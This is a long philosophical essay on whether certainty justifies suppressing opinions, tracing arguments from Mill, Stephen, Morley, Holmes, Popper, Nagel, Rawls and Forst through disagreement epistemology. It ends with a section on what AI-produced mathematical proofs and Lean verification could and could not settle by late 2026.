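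Mill would have agreed about the old gentleman, since he opposed newspapers printing people's private misconduct. As for the Tudors, Mill had already said that whether an opinion is harmful is as open to dispute as whether it is true. Elizabeth had to judge how likely a war was, and by silencing the preachers she hid some of the evidence. If peace followed, she could not tell whether the ban had kept it or there had never been much danger. Stephen could fairly answer that a ruler who expects a civil war cannot safely let the preachers speak just to find out.

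Stephen does most damage to Mill's warning that censors are often wrong. Mill listed judges and emperors who were sincerely and terribly mistaken. But a doctor has no reason to doubt a fever drug that did well in good trials just because Marcus Aurelius misjudged the Christians. Stephen also thought the examples themselves were weak. He defended Pontius Pilate, the Roman governor who sent Jesus to his death, arguing that Pilate had to keep the peace in Palestine, decide as best he could what that required, and act on his decision. A governor who follows this rule will sometimes execute the wrong man, which Stephen regarded as one of the risks of governing.

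Mill also held that we can be rationally sure of an opinion only while others are free to contradict it. Stephen's London Bridge is a counterexample, because nobody needs a free press to be sure that the bridge exists. Anyone who doubts it can walk across it, even if the law forbids denying its existence. The officials cannot check their belief about what daughters owe their fathers in this way, so they depend on hearing from people who disagree. Stephen therefore refutes Mill's general claim but leaves it nearly intact for morals, religion and politics, the subjects governments have usually wanted to censor.

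Even plain facts can change. In 1968 an American businessman bought the London Bridge that Stephen knew, and its granite now covers the outside of a bridge in Arizona. If a law of 1873 had forbidden people to deny that this bridge crossed the Thames, it would eventually have forbidden them to say something true.

Stephen's attack hardly affects Mill's complaint that censors decide a question for other people. Mill never objected to feeling sure of a doctrine, so he already accepted the distinction Stephen draws. They disagree instead about whether a government may decide such questions for people when it thinks the result worth having. Stephen says it may. He thinks compulsion is bad only when its aim is bad, when it will not achieve its aim, or when it achieves its aim but does too much harm.

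That test can give a person with no doubts a reason to hold back. Stephen thought that law and public opinion should scrupulously respect privacy, and he compared regulating family life by law to trying to "pull an eyelash out of a man's eye with a pair of tongs". Tongs are the wrong tool even for someone who is certain the eyelash is there. Likewise, the officials could be quite sure what daughters owe their fathers and still conclude that a policeman is the wrong person to teach it. But this conclusion depends on weighing consequences, and Stephen would let them reach the opposite one if the balance were different.

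### Morley: why the certain might still persuade

John Morley, a journalist and disciple of Mill, answered Stephen in 1873 and returned to the subject a year later in *On Compromise*, a short book about when people may keep quiet about their convictions. Morley urges people with unpopular opinions to state them openly and live by them. This raises the awkward question of why the orthodox should not be equally uncompromising about stamping out heresy.

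Morley thinks anyone who asks this question makes two mistakes. They assume that strong conviction amounts to a belief in one's own infallibility, and that this belief must lead to intolerance.

He answers the first by quoting Samuel Bailey, an English philosopher who wrote in 1826. Bailey argues that a person may consider each of his opinions separately and find it almost impossible that it is false. But when he considers them all together, and remembers how many people have been equally convinced of something else, he must conclude that he is far more likely to be wrong about some than right about all. For example, someone who holds a hundred opinions, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, has only about a 37 per cent chance of being right about all of them, if the errors are independent.

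Morley expects a person who accepts this to go on arguing hard for his views but to stop forcing them on anyone. Giving up force does not follow as easily as he thinks. If the officials ban a hundred doctrines and have a 99 per cent chance of being right about each, they should expect to have silenced about one true doctrine, and they may find that acceptable. Bailey's point does not change how confident they must be before banning a doctrine. Bailey's remark about other people's convictions should worry them more. If many people who felt as sure as the officials do were wrong, the officials may be right less often than 99 times in a hundred when they feel 99 per cent sure.

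Morley's answer to the other mistake is meant for people who have no doubts. However certain you are that an opinion is true, he says, you still have to work out how best to bring other people to share it. "You have not converted a man, because you have silenced him." Threats can change what people do, but they can't change someone's moral opinions any more than they can persuade him that snow is not white. So a government that uses threats mostly produces hypocrites.

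Morley's example is Louis XIV, who in 1685 revoked the Edict of Nantes, the law that had protected French Protestants. Morley says the king drove out many of the most scrupulous people in the country and in effect bribed the weaker ones to fake a conversion. France would have lost these honest people even if Protestant theology were entirely false.

John Locke had made a similar argument in 1689, and his critic Jonas Proast soon pointed out that although force cannot put a belief into anyone's head, it can make people listen to teachers they would otherwise ignore, and some of those people will be convinced. The officials may have no hope of changing the parents in the sect, but they are thinking of the children, who will hear something different at a different school. Mill had also denied that persecution always fails, so he could not have relied on Morley's argument without qualification.

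Locke had a second argument that does not depend on how well force works. Morley points out in a closing note that Locke based toleration on the purpose of government, not on the possibility that our own opinion is wrong. The magistrate looks after civil interests, which do not include the saving of souls, so a ruler who had the true religion would have no more authority to impose it than a ruler who had a false one. Certainty about religion does not weaken this argument. It does depend on agreement about where civil interests end, and Locke drew the line to exclude atheists because he thought that their promises could not bind them. Morley remarks that on this principle the police ought to shut the Hall of Science, a London meeting place for unbelievers.

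Morley also claims that people with the most assured faith have the best reason to rely on persuasion. That is true if they are equally sure that others will listen, but a doctor can have no doubt that fever drugs work and very little confidence that villagers will listen to advice about them.

### Growth and its risks

Morley's main case for liberty starts from the idea that a society grows much as a living thing does. New ideas appear, he says, because people find something inadequate in the old ones, and that inadequacy is worth knowing about even when the new ideas offer the wrong remedy. He gives two reasons for letting all new ideas appear.

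One argument for toleration is that neither the legislature nor anybody else can know for certain which novelties will have lasting value. This argument relies on human fallibility, so it will not persuade someone who is certain that a sect has nothing to offer.

Morley's other reason is that, even if we knew some novelties were diseased growths that would never be of use, the repression needed to destroy them would be too dangerous. It might hold back healthy growth elsewhere and permanently warp the society. He thinks this risk increases as a society becomes more complex.

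This could happen with the sect. To keep its teaching out of print, the ministry needs inspectors to read newspapers, a list of forbidden doctrines, and courts for the doubtful cases. A nurse who has noticed that patients in the public hospitals die alone now hesitates to write an article about it, because the sect says the same thing. The ministry can therefore discourage accurate reporting even if it is right about the sect.

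Morley thinks that officials who are certain about the doctrine should still hold back, because they cannot foresee everything that a ban will do to the rest of society. This argument would not apply to someone who could foresee all of it, and Morley comes close to admitting this in his closing note. If people believe that the book of social or moral knowledge is complete, he writes, "much of the foundation of Mr. Mill's doctrine would disappear". He then says that anyone who wants to be governed on that belief, one case at a time, should envy the Byzantine Empire of the ninth and tenth centuries, where the church was thoroughly subordinate to the state. This is a good joke at Stephen's expense, but it does not answer the problem, since the Byzantines only believed that they had the whole truth.

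The same note gives a reason that does not depend on ignorance. Morley says that governments that can ban a vice neglect slower remedies that would work better. A law against drunkenness is quick and neat, and once it has passed, nobody gets round to improving drinkers' houses or giving them somewhere else to spend the evening. In the same way, a ministry that has closed the sect's schools may think it has dealt with the matter and never build the clinic. Perfect knowledge would not prevent this, because the failure is one of effort. Morley says that this neglect has always happened, but he gives no cases, and a determined government could presumably do both.

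Morley also thinks false opinions do little harm in a healthy society. In his view, the French philosophers did not cause the Revolution, because misery and bad government had already prepared people to listen to them. If this is true, the officials have less to gain by silencing the sect than they suppose. But Morley says material conditions limit the good that ideas can do as well as the harm, so less should be lost by silencing a true opinion too. Silencing the sect would still require inspectors and courts and would still frighten the nurse, so his view still favours leaving the sect alone.

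### An infallible pope and fallible Catholics

Morley says that even a man who thought himself infallible, "from the Pope of Rome down to the editor of the daily newspaper", might choose not to use force. Papal infallibility was topical because the First Vatican Council, a meeting of the Catholic bishops, had defined it as doctrine in July 1870. The doctrine says only that the Pope cannot err when, as teacher of all Christians, he defines a doctrine of faith or morals for the whole Church to hold.

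In November 1874 William Gladstone, who had lost office as prime minister that year, published a pamphlet against the decree of papal infallibility. He argued that nobody could now become a Catholic without giving up moral and mental freedom and leaving his loyalty as a citizen at the mercy of someone else. He thought the decree's restriction to "faith or morals" gave little protection, because almost everything a person does is a matter of morals. Scarre, in *Fallible Infallibility?*, reads the pamphlet beside *On Liberty* and reports that it surprised many people.

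Suppose that the officials are Catholics, that the Pope has condemned teaching like the sect's, and that the 1870 doctrine of papal infallibility is true. The officials then have an answer that cannot be wrong. But they must still work out for themselves whether that answer justifies locking the school, and they can make mistakes in doing so.

People who submit to an infallible authority must first use their own reason to recognise it, as the Protestant writer William Chillingworth argued about the church in 1638. An Anglican, a Muslim and a Catholic may each be sure they have found an infallible source, but at least two of them are mistaken.

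The officials must also work out which statements are infallible and what they mean. In 1864 Pius IX issued the *Syllabus of Errors*, a list of condemned propositions that included several in favour of religious freedom. Gladstone took it to be binding on Catholics in the strongest sense. John Henry Newman, an English convert to Catholicism, replied in 1875 that the *Syllabus* had no dogmatic force, and that only theologians working over time could settle exactly what a papal statement requires. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that every person has a right to religious freedom. A Catholic official who had persecuted his neighbours because of the *Syllabus* would have found it hard to justify this by what his Church later taught.

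Finally, the officials have to apply the ruling. Newman pointed out that infallible statements are general, while people use conscience to judge particular acts. The officials could not work out from any papal definition of children's duties whether a particular newspaper does enough harm in its town to be worth closing.

If the officials are 95 per cent sure at each of these three steps, and the possible mistakes are independent, they can be only about 86 per cent sure that the ruling has led them to the right conclusion. They may have other evidence, but the infallibility of the source does not raise this figure. Because 86 per cent is below the 90 per cent threshold in the earlier example, the officials should leave the schools open.

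Newman saw a limit to this argument. His *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent*, published in the year of the decree, distinguishes certitude from infallibility. He is certain of what he did yesterday, although his memory is not infallible, and he can likewise be certain that the Church is infallible without being infallible himself. This is Stephen's point about London Bridge, though Stephen disliked this use of it. If the officials are 99 per cent sure of each step, their confidence in the conclusion is about 97 per cent, which is again above the threshold. A fallible person can therefore be very sure of what an infallible authority requires, but no surer than he is entitled to be of his own judgement in finding it out.

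The three steps are also unlikely to be independent in practice. Officials who already dislike the sect may choose the authority that condemns it, read the condemnation broadly, and apply it to the sect before anyone else. They would need critics to catch this bias, and the sect's members have the strongest motive to look for it. So Mill's demand for open contradiction still applies to the officials even if nobody may contradict the Pope.

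### Holmes: the logic of persecution

In August 1918 Jacob Abrams and several other immigrants from Russia distributed leaflets in New York, throwing some from a window. The leaflets attacked President Wilson for sending troops to Russia, and one called for a general strike. A federal court gave Abrams and two others twenty years in prison under the wartime Espionage Act. In November 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by seven votes to two, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the dissent.

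Holmes had held Stephen's view not long before. In June 1918 the judge Learned Hand wrote to him that we should tolerate opposing opinions because our own are only provisional hypotheses. Holmes replied that a person who cared enough about stopping an opinion would not be put off by the suggestion that he might be wrong, since "that is the condition of every act". He compared free speech with freedom from vaccination, which a government overrides when it thinks the danger serious. In March 1919 he wrote the Court's unanimous opinions upholding several convictions for speaking against the war.

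Holmes's dissent in *Abrams* begins its defence of free speech with the censor's reasoning. He finds persecution for opinions "perfectly logical". If you have no doubt of your premises or your power, he writes, and want a particular result with all your heart, you will naturally write your wishes into law and sweep away the opposition. Allowing opponents to speak suggests that you think their speech has no effect, that you do not care wholeheartedly about the result, or that you doubt your power or your premises.

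Holmes says that people who have realised that "time has upset many fighting faiths" may come to believe, more firmly than they believe the foundations of their own conduct, that they will reach the good they want through "free trade in ideas". He holds that the best test of truth is whether a thought wins acceptance in competition with others. He calls this the theory of the American Constitution, and describes it as an experiment.

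In the dissent, Holmes writes that we constantly have to bet on prophecies based on imperfect knowledge, so he still thinks, as he told Hand, that possible error is no reason to stop acting. But he has added a belief about the long run, that societies which silence dissent do badly over time. Someone who is sure of each of his convictions, and surer still of this belief, has a reason to tolerate an opinion even if he has no doubt that it is wrong.

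But Holmes's list of motives for allowing opposition is too short. A government may be sure of its premises and its power, care deeply about the result, and still want other things, such as honest citizens or a press that nobody fears. Its officials may also think, as Locke did, that the matter is not theirs to decide. Persecution follows logically from certainty only for someone who wants one result and does not care what else is lost in getting it.

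The appeal to history works best on people who have never considered it. A person without doubts can agree that time has upset many faiths and reply that it will not upset his. He should then be able to say what he has that earlier believers lacked. Conviction is not enough, because they had it too. As Holmes wrote in a 1918 article, "We have been cock-sure of many things that were not so." A better method might be enough. Doctors who test fever drugs can point to one, and they learn more about fevers from its past results than from the history of religions.

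Competition is also a weaker test of truth than Mill's, because a thought may win acceptance by being flattering or simple. Holmes was sceptical about truth in general, and used to say that truth was the majority vote of the nation that could beat all the others. Mill knew that majorities can be wrong, and wanted opinions to survive objections rather than just become popular.

Holmes's position was also easier to hold in *Abrams* because the stakes were low. He thought nobody could suppose a "silly leaflet" by an unknown man presented any immediate danger. He would protect opinions that we loathe and believe to be deadly, except when they threaten the country so immediately that only an instant check can save it. An official who is certain that disaster is at hand will claim the exception, and somebody else has to judge the claim.

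Holmes relies on a judge to restrain people who are certain, and this may be his most useful answer to them. He does not expect to talk them out of their certainty. The Constitution forbids officials to act on it, because the people who adopted the rule could expect that some officials would feel certain. An official who holds back only because of this rule may not be tolerating anyone.

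## From doubt to reasonable disagreement, 1945 to 2024

Holmes relied on a constitution to restrain officials who feel certain. After the Second World War, philosophers looked for a reason for toleration that such officials could accept. Most kept the old observation that sincere people reach opposite conclusions and that any of them may be mistaken. But they did not want toleration to depend on people holding their beliefs weakly, because toleration would then fail with the people most inclined to persecute.

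### Popper: other people as a means of finding errors

The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper stayed closest to the old argument. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he traced the origins of totalitarian government to appealing but false ideas that went back to ancient Greece, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

Popper returned to toleration in a lecture he gave at Tübingen in 1981 and Vienna in 1982, published as *Duldsamkeit und intellektuelle Verantwortlichkeit* (1982), or "Toleration and Intellectual Responsibility". The lecture honoured Leopold Lucas, a historian who died in the Theresienstadt concentration camp. Popper told his audience that intellectuals had invented mass murder in the name of an idea, and that they could do much good if they stopped setting people against each other.

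Popper starts from Voltaire, who held that toleration follows from the insight that we are fallible, so we should forgive one another's follies. Popper adds a distinction between truth and certainty, which he credits to the Greek poet Xenophanes. A statement is true if it agrees with the facts, but nobody has an infallible test for truth, so people can say something true without being able to be sure of it. This separates Popper from relativists, who think all claims are more or less equally defensible. He thought relativism led to lawlessness and the rule of force.

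Popper bases rational discussion on the idea that I may be wrong and you may be right, or that we may both be wrong. He says that if we weigh the reasons as impersonally as we can, we almost always come closer to the truth, even when we don't end up agreeing. Because we hope to learn from other people, he argues, we must not only tolerate them but also treat them as potential equals. He adds that we need others, especially people who grew up with different ideas, to find our mistakes.

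On this view, the sect is useful to the officials because it is strange to them. Its members have not read the same books or sat in the same meetings, so they may notice something that the whole ministry has missed. Popper therefore gives the officials something to gain by restraint, while a warning that they may be wrong only frightens them. But the gain matters only to people who think they still have something to learn. Popper questions the honesty of fanatics. He asks whether they have really examined their convictions, and suggests that fanaticism is often an attempt to drown out a disbelief they will not admit. That may be true of some persecutors, but an official can be calm, well read and entirely sure.

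Popper would not tolerate everything. A student magazine in New Zealand reported him as saying that democracy will tolerate everyone except the intolerant, according to Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*. He thought that the Weimar Republic had destroyed itself by giving the intolerant a legal right to be tolerated. He called this danger the "paradox of tolerance", the subject of a 2025 Popper Memorial Lecture (LSE, *Tolerance and freedom of expression*). In 1945 he had written that he would rather answer intolerant doctrines with argument, and claimed a right to suppress them only if their followers refused to argue and turned to violence. The sect prints its case in a newspaper, so by this standard the officials should answer it in print.

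### Why doubt is a poor foundation

Popper was a fallibilist who believed in truth and in progress towards it. Other writers have based toleration on the stronger, sceptical claim that nobody can know which religion or way of life is right. This claim does not lead to toleration by itself. A government minister who thinks all religions equally unproven may still want public order and decide that one church is easier to manage than six. The historian Richard Tuck has argued that several sceptical writers of the sixteenth century reasoned this way and favoured a single public religion for the sake of peace. A sceptic needs some other value, such as a dislike of force, to have a reason to tolerate a sect, and someone with no doubts can hold that value too.

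Scepticism also has little appeal for believers, who would have to give up part of their religion to accept toleration on these terms. A sceptic who becomes convinced, whether by an argument, a conversion or an adviser, loses his reason for restraint just when he needs it.

Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, nevertheless argued in 1974 that liberals need a sceptical premise. He was criticising John Rawls, who had asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose if they did not know their own religion, talents or place in society. Rawls thought they would choose equal liberty of conscience, because nobody would risk finding his own religion forbidden. Dworkin replied that if there were a religious truth that people could discover, they might agree in advance to suppress false views, even if those views turned out to be their own.

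In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel (1987) reports that Rawls denied relying on any such doubt. Rawls said that everyone may have a duty to obey God and accept the truth, but that this does not settle how to regulate the claims people make on each other in the name of religion.

The British political theorist Brian Barry openly accepted a sceptical premise in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). He wanted to justify liberal rights to people with very different ideas of a good life, so he could not follow Mill in praising independent judgement. Voorhoeve, in *Mill and Barry on the Foundations of Liberal Rights*, illustrates the problem with the monastic principles of St John Cassian, under which a monk who did anything without his master's permission committed theft. Families in a sect that also prized obedience would have a fair complaint against a state that set out to make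 their children independent.

Barry looked for institutions that everyone could reasonably accept if they wanted informed and unforced agreement. A conservative Catholic might object that it is only reasonable to accept institutions that favour the true faith. Barry answered that great thinkers have argued for rival views of the good life for centuries without reaching a consensus, even when they were honest and free to inquire. He concluded that nobody can be certain enough of any such view to be justified in imposing it on people who reject it, though he did not ask anyone to stop living by their own. In the terms used earlier, he claimed that for doctrines about how to live, *p* never exceeds the threshold for coercion.

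Barry also thought that philosophers who tried to avoid relying on doubt held an unstable position. He questioned how someone certain of a view could also think it reasonable for others to reject it.

Voorhoeve replies that Barry's premise has the defect Barry found in Mill's, because many people cannot accept it without giving up a central conviction. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1965 that human reason can know God with certainty, and that revelation lets everyone know religious truths "with solid certitude". Less than three weeks later, the council issued its declaration on the right to religious freedom. The bishops based this right on human dignity, so they evidently did not think Catholics had to become less certain to tolerate other religions.

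Barry's argument has difficulties even for people who share his doubts. The political theorist Andrei Bespalov points out that people disagree about justice as deeply as about the good life, so the same scepticism would seem to weaken Barry's own principles. Doubt also would not stop Lewis's Inquisitor, who thinks that souls are at stake. Barry's evidence is that nobody has yet found a way to produce agreement, so if someone did, Barry would have a much weaker argument against imposing the result on the few who still disagreed.

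### Nagel: believing something and enforcing it

Nagel, an American philosopher, begins with Robert Frost's joke that a liberal is someone who can't take his own side in an argument. He thinks the joke points to a real puzzle about why people who believe their religion is true should hold back out of deference to beliefs they think are false.

Nagel's example is a Catholic considering whether to restrict Protestant worship. The Catholic may think this would save Protestants from damnation and promote the true faith. Protestants would deny both, but the two sides can agree that it would prevent people from practising their religion, which neither would want to suffer. That shared description seems to give them a basis for an impartial decision. But, as Nagel notes, the Catholic can reply that how bad it is to prevent people from practising a religion depends on whether the religion is true.

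To answer this, Nagel proposes "epistemological restraint". To believe something is to believe that it is true, but from the outside, my believing something is very different from its being true. If I can show others that my belief is true only by assuming my own starting point, then "the state should do this because it is true" amounts to "the state should do this because I believe it". My grounds may still be good enough for me to live by the belief, but Nagel thinks that using state power requires a higher standard.

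To meet that standard, people must be able to share their grounds fully, so that others can judge on the same basis. They must also expect that their opponents' error can be explained by something more than "they do not see the truth", such as missing evidence or a bad inference. Religious faith fails this test, because reporting a revelation does not give it to the listener. Most factual disagreements and many moral ones pass, even if the two sides never agree. In 1987 Nagel thought that disputes about abortion, sexual conduct and killing animals for food failed, because the arguments on each side end in personal moral conviction. He did not apply the restraint to the death penalty or nuclear weapons, because the state has to have some policy on them.

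The officials can show a mother in the sect's village the results of the fever trials and explain that prayer seems to work because most fevers pass anyway. They cannot show in the same way that their view of what daughters owe their fathers is right. When an elder of the sect asks them to justify it, they may give several good arguments and still end with a conviction he does not share. By Nagel's test, they may not close a school because of that conviction. The test does less to protect the teaching about prayer, since the officials have public grounds for thinking it false. To defend that teaching, the sect needs Mill's argument for letting it answer, or an estimate of the harm that closing the schools would do.

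Williams objected that Nagel's distinction gives great importance to a difference in procedure, while a believer who is not a liberal cares about the outcome. If the sect's children drift away to the cities, the elders will take little comfort that nobody closed the schools. Williams still thought that a liberal state could decently use the distinction to defend its actions.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a more damaging objection in 1990. A person who acts on a well-grounded belief does so because he takes it to be true, and the fact that it is his own plays no part in his reasoning. It is therefore hard to see why he should treat the belief as merely his.

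By 1991 Nagel no longer accepted his own argument about belief and truth. He kept its conclusion but based it on the moral claim that forcing people to serve an end they have no adequate reason to share uses them as mere means, even if the end is their own good. In *Moral Epistemology*, an essay on the public control of biomedicine, he continued to hold that some moral grounds are suitable for guiding a person's own conduct but not for justifying official acts.

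This change matters if the officials become certain. Under a rule about the quality of evidence, they can say that their evidence is now good enough, but a rule against using people as means still applies when the evidence improves. They have to accept that rule, though, and they may think they are not using anybody when they rescue a child from a false teaching.

Williams similarly held that people who claim political authority must have something to say to each person they constrain about why they may do so. Otherwise they are treating some of their own citizens as enemies, as the Spartans treated the helots they had subjugated. If the officials say only "We are certain that you are wrong", they explain why they want to close the schools but give the sect's members no reason to accept their authority to do it.

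### Rawls and Forst: rejecting a view without being unreasonable

In *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls tried to explain why disagreement lasts even among people who think carefully and mean well. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. The evidence on a question may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may still disagree about their weight. And how each person assesses evidence and weighs values depends on their whole experience of life, which differs from everyone else's.

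Imagine two sisters who grew up in the sect and whose father is now old and ill. The elder thinks the younger should give up her place at a university to nurse him, and the younger disagrees. They know the same facts about his illness, and both value gratitude and independence. But the elder remembers him sitting up with her through a fever, and the younger remembers him burning her books. Neither can point to a mistake in the other's reasoning.

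Rawls says the sisters can recognise all this without doubting their own conclusions. The burdens of judgment explain why free people do not converge on one view, but one view could still be right, and some people could know which one. The burdens affect what people may demand of each other. Rawls's reasonable person offers others terms they could accept, and will not use state power to repress views that are not unreasonable. Rawls thinks people who want to enforce their doctrine on the grounds that it is true are making a claim that anyone could make, and that nobody can justify to citizens in general.

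Some believers reject even this modest account. The philosopher Leif Wenar argued in 1995 that many religions hold that God has made the truth plain to everyone. On that view, people who reject the truth are turning away from what they could see, rather than struggling with complex evidence. If Rawls calls these believers unreasonable, he excludes by definition some of the people he most needed to persuade. *Toleration and the character of pluralism* describes a different challenge, made by Raz, who thinks that conflict and hostility between people facing political problems are inevitable and appropriate. If he is right, Rawls expects more goodwill from citizens than they can or should have.

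Forst traces the idea of reasonable disagreement back to Bayle, who argued in 1686 that if the true church had a right to persecute, every church would claim that right, since each believes itself the true one. In his history of toleration, *Toleration in Conflict*, Forst reads Bayle as saying that reason can neither prove nor refute a religious faith. A believer can therefore be entirely firm in his faith, with no need to think he may be wrong, and still see that other people can reasonably reject it. Because he wants others to justify any force they use on him, he owes them a justification they cannot reasonably reject for any force he uses on them, and he cannot draw one from his faith.

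Forst's argument avoids the main objection to Barry, since a believer can accept it without becoming any less sure. But he must accept that his faith goes beyond what he can prove. A Catholic who thinks reason can prove God's existence will not accept this, and neither will an official who thinks science has shown how families ought to live. They will say they have given their proof and that anyone still unconvinced has stopped listening. Forst must then show that the unconvinced are still reasonable, which is part of what the two sides are arguing about.

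### Should disagreement lower confidence?

Rawls and Forst assume that people can stay sure of a view while admitting that others reasonably reject it. Since the early 2000s, philosophers who study disagreement have tested this assumption on simple cases.

David Christensen imagined two friends, equally good at arithmetic and equally alert, who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One works out that each person owes 43 dollars, and the other gets 45. If each is right 95 times out of a hundred, each can be 95 per cent sure before they compare answers. Once they find that they disagree, each should be only about 50 per cent sure, because each is as likely as the other to have made the mistake.

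Christensen and Adam Elga concluded that people should move their views a long way towards those of anyone they have reason to consider an equally good judge. If they are right, Barry's worry was justified, and serious disagreement gives people a reason for doubt as well as restraint. Thomas Kelly holds instead that it also matters who has reasoned well. If one friend added correctly, she has better support for her answer than he has for his, and she need not give up all of that support because he made a mistake. But both friends may feel that they added correctly.

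The argument for lowering confidence protects the sect less than one might expect. To count someone as an equally good judge, I need reasons to trust his judgment that don't depend on our dispute. The officials disagree with the sect about medicine, schooling, marriage and scripture, so they will probably conclude that its members are poor judges, and the sect will probably conclude the same about them. Elga thinks this is often true of people on opposite sides of a moral or political dispute, and that they then need not give each other's views equal weight. People therefore have the most reason to doubt their own views when they disagree with someone who shares most of their other beliefs, such as a member of another branch of the same church.

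It also matters whether one side has a better-informed adviser. Suppose one of the friends at the restaurant uses a calculator that is wrong once in a thousand times. If its answer differs from the one the other friend worked out in her head, there is about a 98 per cent chance that the calculator is right, and she should abandon her answer. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends deference even about morals and religion. She argues that everyone has to trust their own faculties, and that consistency then commits them to trusting some other people as authorities. She thinks believing on authority is part of governing oneself conscientiously.

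So if the officials consult a scholar of family life with a better record than theirs, they may have good reason to become more confident. The sect's members have no such reason if they do not know or accept that record, and they may have a scholar of their own. The friends can trust the calculator because they can both check its past answers by hand, but nobody can check a scholar's past verdicts on what daughters owe their fathers in that way. The two sides therefore now disagree about advisers as well as about daughters.

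Under Nagel's 1987 test, it matters whether the adviser gives reasons. If the scholar explains her conclusion, the officials can pass the explanation on to the sect, whose members can then judge it. If she gives only a verdict, the officials are in much the same position as a person who reports a revelation. Bespalov's proposed "fallibilistic" amendment to Rawls has a similar effect. It would count the use of political power as legitimate only when the reasons for it are open to reasonable criticism, which excludes appeals to God's grace and self-vindicating conspiracy theories. By this standard, an adviser could greatly improve the officials' own beliefs without giving them anything more to say to the sect.

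### Mill, cognitive bias and the internet

Jacobson, who defended Mill's case for free speech in 2021, is more interested in the fallibility of groups than of individuals. He argues that for Mill's uncompromising position to be right, people would have to be strongly conformist and prone to biases that leave their beliefs unjustified unless society protects unpopular opinions. He thinks they quite likely are. People adopt their peers' views, notice evidence that confirms what they already think, and avoid hearing the other side. When like-minded people gather, their views become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization.

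Mill described much of this when he wrote about people's trust in their "world", but Jacobson explains how confidence can grow without any new evidence. If a ministry hires people who dislike the sect and then closes the one newspaper that disagrees with them, its officials will probably become steadily more confident. Relying on experts does not solve the problem, because experts conform too and are reliable only where institutions allow dissent. Jacobson adds that even if there are moral experts, people who take their moral, religious or political beliefs on authority are especially likely to hold them as dead dogma. He also warns that banning one class of opinions gives people an incentive to stretch the class to cover other opinions they despise.

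Jacobson acknowledges that he cannot establish the psychology in an essay mainly about how to interpret Mill. Even if people have all these biases, it does not follow that only complete freedom of speech can correct them. Medical researchers reduce bias by hiding from both doctors and patients who has received the drug, and this would work even in a country that censored its newspapers. No similar procedure exists for the question about daughters, so Jacobson's argument, like Mill's, is strongest there.

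Jacobson's argument also assumes that people who are free to hear their opponents will hear them. Blasi's 2024 essay on whether *On Liberty* is obsolete examines how far digital technology has undermined this assumption. Speakers now compete for attention at a speed that tempts them to exaggerate, and the companies that control what people see favor what attracts clicks over what is accurate. Readers can more easily shut out the strongest challenges to their beliefs. People can also defeat an opinion without banning or answering it, by flooding the public with other messages.

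This would reduce what the officials can learn from letting the sect publish. The 98 per cent confidence they reached after ten years of open argument assumed that any good evidence for the sect's teaching would very probably come to light. If the flood left such evidence only a 20 per cent chance of reaching them, ten years without it should raise their confidence from 80 to only about 83 per cent, little higher than if they had banned the sect from publishing.

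Blasi still does not think Mill is obsolete. Mill claimed absolute protection only for what he called thought and discussion, and Blasi argues that disinformation and harassment fall outside that category. He also thinks that technology has helped new voices find audiences and made knowledge far easier to look up. He suggests that Mill's best idea may be that a society's well-being depends on its ability to correct its beliefs, and that this ability matters most when correction is hardest. Mill published *On Liberty* in 1859 despite having complained in 1836 that the world "reads too much and too quickly to read well".

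## What AI systems could and could not settle by late 2026

When the officials ask an AI system about the sect, the sect's elders have no reason to accept the answer unless they can check it, or at least see that someone they trust has checked it. If the answer is that 391 is 17 times 23, an elder can do the multiplication himself, regardless of who built the system or what its makers think of religion. If the answer is that daughters do not owe their fathers lifelong obedience, he can't check it by calculation. By late 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades, and other people could confirm many of the solutions, but nobody could say how often the same systems were right about moral questions such as what daughters owe their fathers.

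### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics has the strictest check. A person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the earlier ones. Anyone who runs the program gets the same result, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos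 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others relied. OpenAI revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Within four days, it had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722, a little over 2 per cent.

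The true error rate could be much higher, because readers had hardly begun checking the papers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, judged seven relevant, and found that only one had a formal proof. Even specialists cannot understand some of the papers. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". The output of one OpenAI model therefore contradicted that of another, and a reader without a formal proof or an expert could not tell which was right.

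Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries about the proofs that have no Lean version.

### What the check certifies

Even a proof that passes a computer check needs a human reader. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published Lean code with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the code with OpenAI's written paper and found that they do not match.

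They show how this can happen with a small example. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. It is true that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but they wrote a bad proof of this theorem, which factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the real value is 1. They then asked ChatGPT to turn the bad proof into Lean. It returned a good proof, based on the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the computer accepted it. The theorem was now certain, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

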